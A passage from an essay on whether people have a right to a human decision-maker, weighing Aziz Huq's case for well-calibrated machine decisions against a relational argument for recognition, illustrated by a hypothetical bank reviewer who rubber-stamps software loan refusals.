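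He takes an example from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check had flagged her by mistake. No one discovered the mistake until one conscientious official looked into her case. This seems to show that people need a human to turn to.

Huq replies that a reviewer who corrects one mistake may make others. In 2005 the US Supreme Court gave federal judges more freedom to depart from sentencing guidelines. Differences between judges' sentences then grew, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. Studies also found that predictions became less accurate when probation officers overrode a risk assessment. A right to appeal would attract people with bad cases as well as good ones, and those with more money or knowledge would probably use it more.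 Huq thinks it is usually better to fix a faulty system for everybody than to correct its mistakes one case at a time.

These are strong points about accuracy, but they don't answer the relational argument, which doesn't depend on humans being more accurate than machines. His replies about discrimination and privacy don't answer it either. He also considers the worry that automation gives governments and large companies too much power, and doubts that scattered individuals could restore the balance by demanding human decisions, but this too is a question about results.

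Huq comes closer to the relational argument when he asks whether people have an interest in taking part, for its own sake, in decisions about them. He argues that American law mainly protects a defendant's choice of lawyer, not personal participation. But a lawyer speaks to a judge or jury, so the example shows only that people can be heard through someone else, not that nobody needs to listen. In a footnote, Huq considers the legal philosopher T. R. S. Allan's view that the law's moral claim on citizens rests on their taking part as responsible equals. He admits he may not have a complete answer to this view and says only that he finds it unconvincing.

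Huq's point about dignity is harder to dismiss. A welfare claimant may have to describe her failings to a powerful stranger who decides in a few minutes and may dislike her. Huq thinks an impersonal machine might often protect her dignity better. This is a good argument against forcing a human decision on everyone, but sparing her an unpleasant encounter is not the same as recognising her.

Huq also suspects that the wish for a human decider is "little more than an aesthetic preference", which the next generation may not share. Defenders of human marking face the same challenge. The political scientist Virginia Eubanks values the empathy and connection possible when people meet officials. Huq answers that large public programmes such as Britain's National Health Service achieved a great deal without relying on the empathy of individual officials. That is a good reply if empathy matters because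 it improves decisions, but not if being understood matters in itself.

Huq proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead of a right to a human one. The software would have to use sound training data, meet the industry's usual standards, and respect due process, privacy and equality. Audits could check this for everyone, including people who never complain. Such a right might have helped Catherine Taylor more than a right of appeal, but it would not satisfy someone who wants recognition.

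Huq would keep machines out of decisions that need moral judgement, which include much of what courts do. He and Susienka might therefore both want a human judge for Daniel, the burglar whom software sentenced correctly. But Huq's reason is that machines are not capable of moral judgement and will not be in the foreseeable future. Susienka would still object to a system that was capable of it, but Huq's objection would no longer apply.

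### The reviewer who signs

Suppose a bank employs Tom to review the loan applications that its software recommends refusing. He gets 200 a day, which leaves him two minutes for each. He has to write to his manager whenever he disagrees with the software, and he signs nearly all of the refusals.

Tom is what engineers call a "human in the loop". Yeung's *A study of the implications of advanced digital technologies (including AI systems)* (2018) is a draft for the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. It identifies how hard it is to divide responsibility between people and machines in such arrangements. If the software turns out to discriminate, the bank can point out that Tom approved every refusal. Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* compares people in his position to the part of a car that crumples in a crash. That part protects the driver, while the nearest human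 protects the system by taking the blame. This is roughly the reverse of agency laundering, because the bank shifts blame to a person instead of the software.

Yeung argues that those who profit from these systems must answer for their harmful effects, which would put the blame on the bank. Her chapter in Yeung and Lodge's *Algorithmic Regulation* (2019) also separates the worry that no human can take responsibility for a decision from the worry that people cannot take part in it or contest it. Tom's applicants could be fully able to contest his decisions even though nobody had taken responsibility for them, since two minutes is not enough time for him to make a decision his own. Training might not help much, since Susienka cites studies in which AI recommendations strongly influenced professionals who were generally aware of the systems' limits.

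For an applicant to get recognition from Tom, he would have to:

1. read her application and anything she has added, preferably before he sees the recommendation;
2. form his own view of whether she should get the loan;
3. be free to act on that view without being punished for it;
4. reply to her in his own name, answering what she said, so that she can respond.

They would not have to meet, just as the editor and the novelist did not have to. But without the reply, Tom could consider her case with great care and she would not know it, so their awareness would not be mutual.

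How often Tom agrees with the software is a poor guide to whether he does any of this, since he might read everything and still agree 98% of the time because the software is good. The bank could insert some wrong recommendations to test whether he notices, but he could catch them all by comparing figures, without thinking about the applicants. It is therefore much easier for regulators to check whether a reviewer finds errors than whether he recognises the people being judged. They can at least require that he has time, authority and a way to reply.

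EU law may not require even that much. If meaningful review means checking the procedure, Tom does not have to form his own view. If it means reconsidering the case, he has to do the first three things on the list, but the bank could still leave the explanation to its software.

If each application took half an hour to review, the bank would need 15 people like Tom. If only one applicant in 15 asked for a review, Tom could do the work alone, so there is a good practical argument for offering human review on request. But the applicants who most need a review may not know that they can ask for one, and Tom may be less accurate than the software he overrules. Letting him overturn only refusals would not solve the accuracy problem, because a loan that an applicant cannot repay harms her as well as the bank.

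The bank could let the software decide and have Tom explain the decisions and listen to objections. The widow would then have someone to tell about her missed payments. But Tom would not be judging her application, and he could not give her the loan even if she convinced him that she deserved it.
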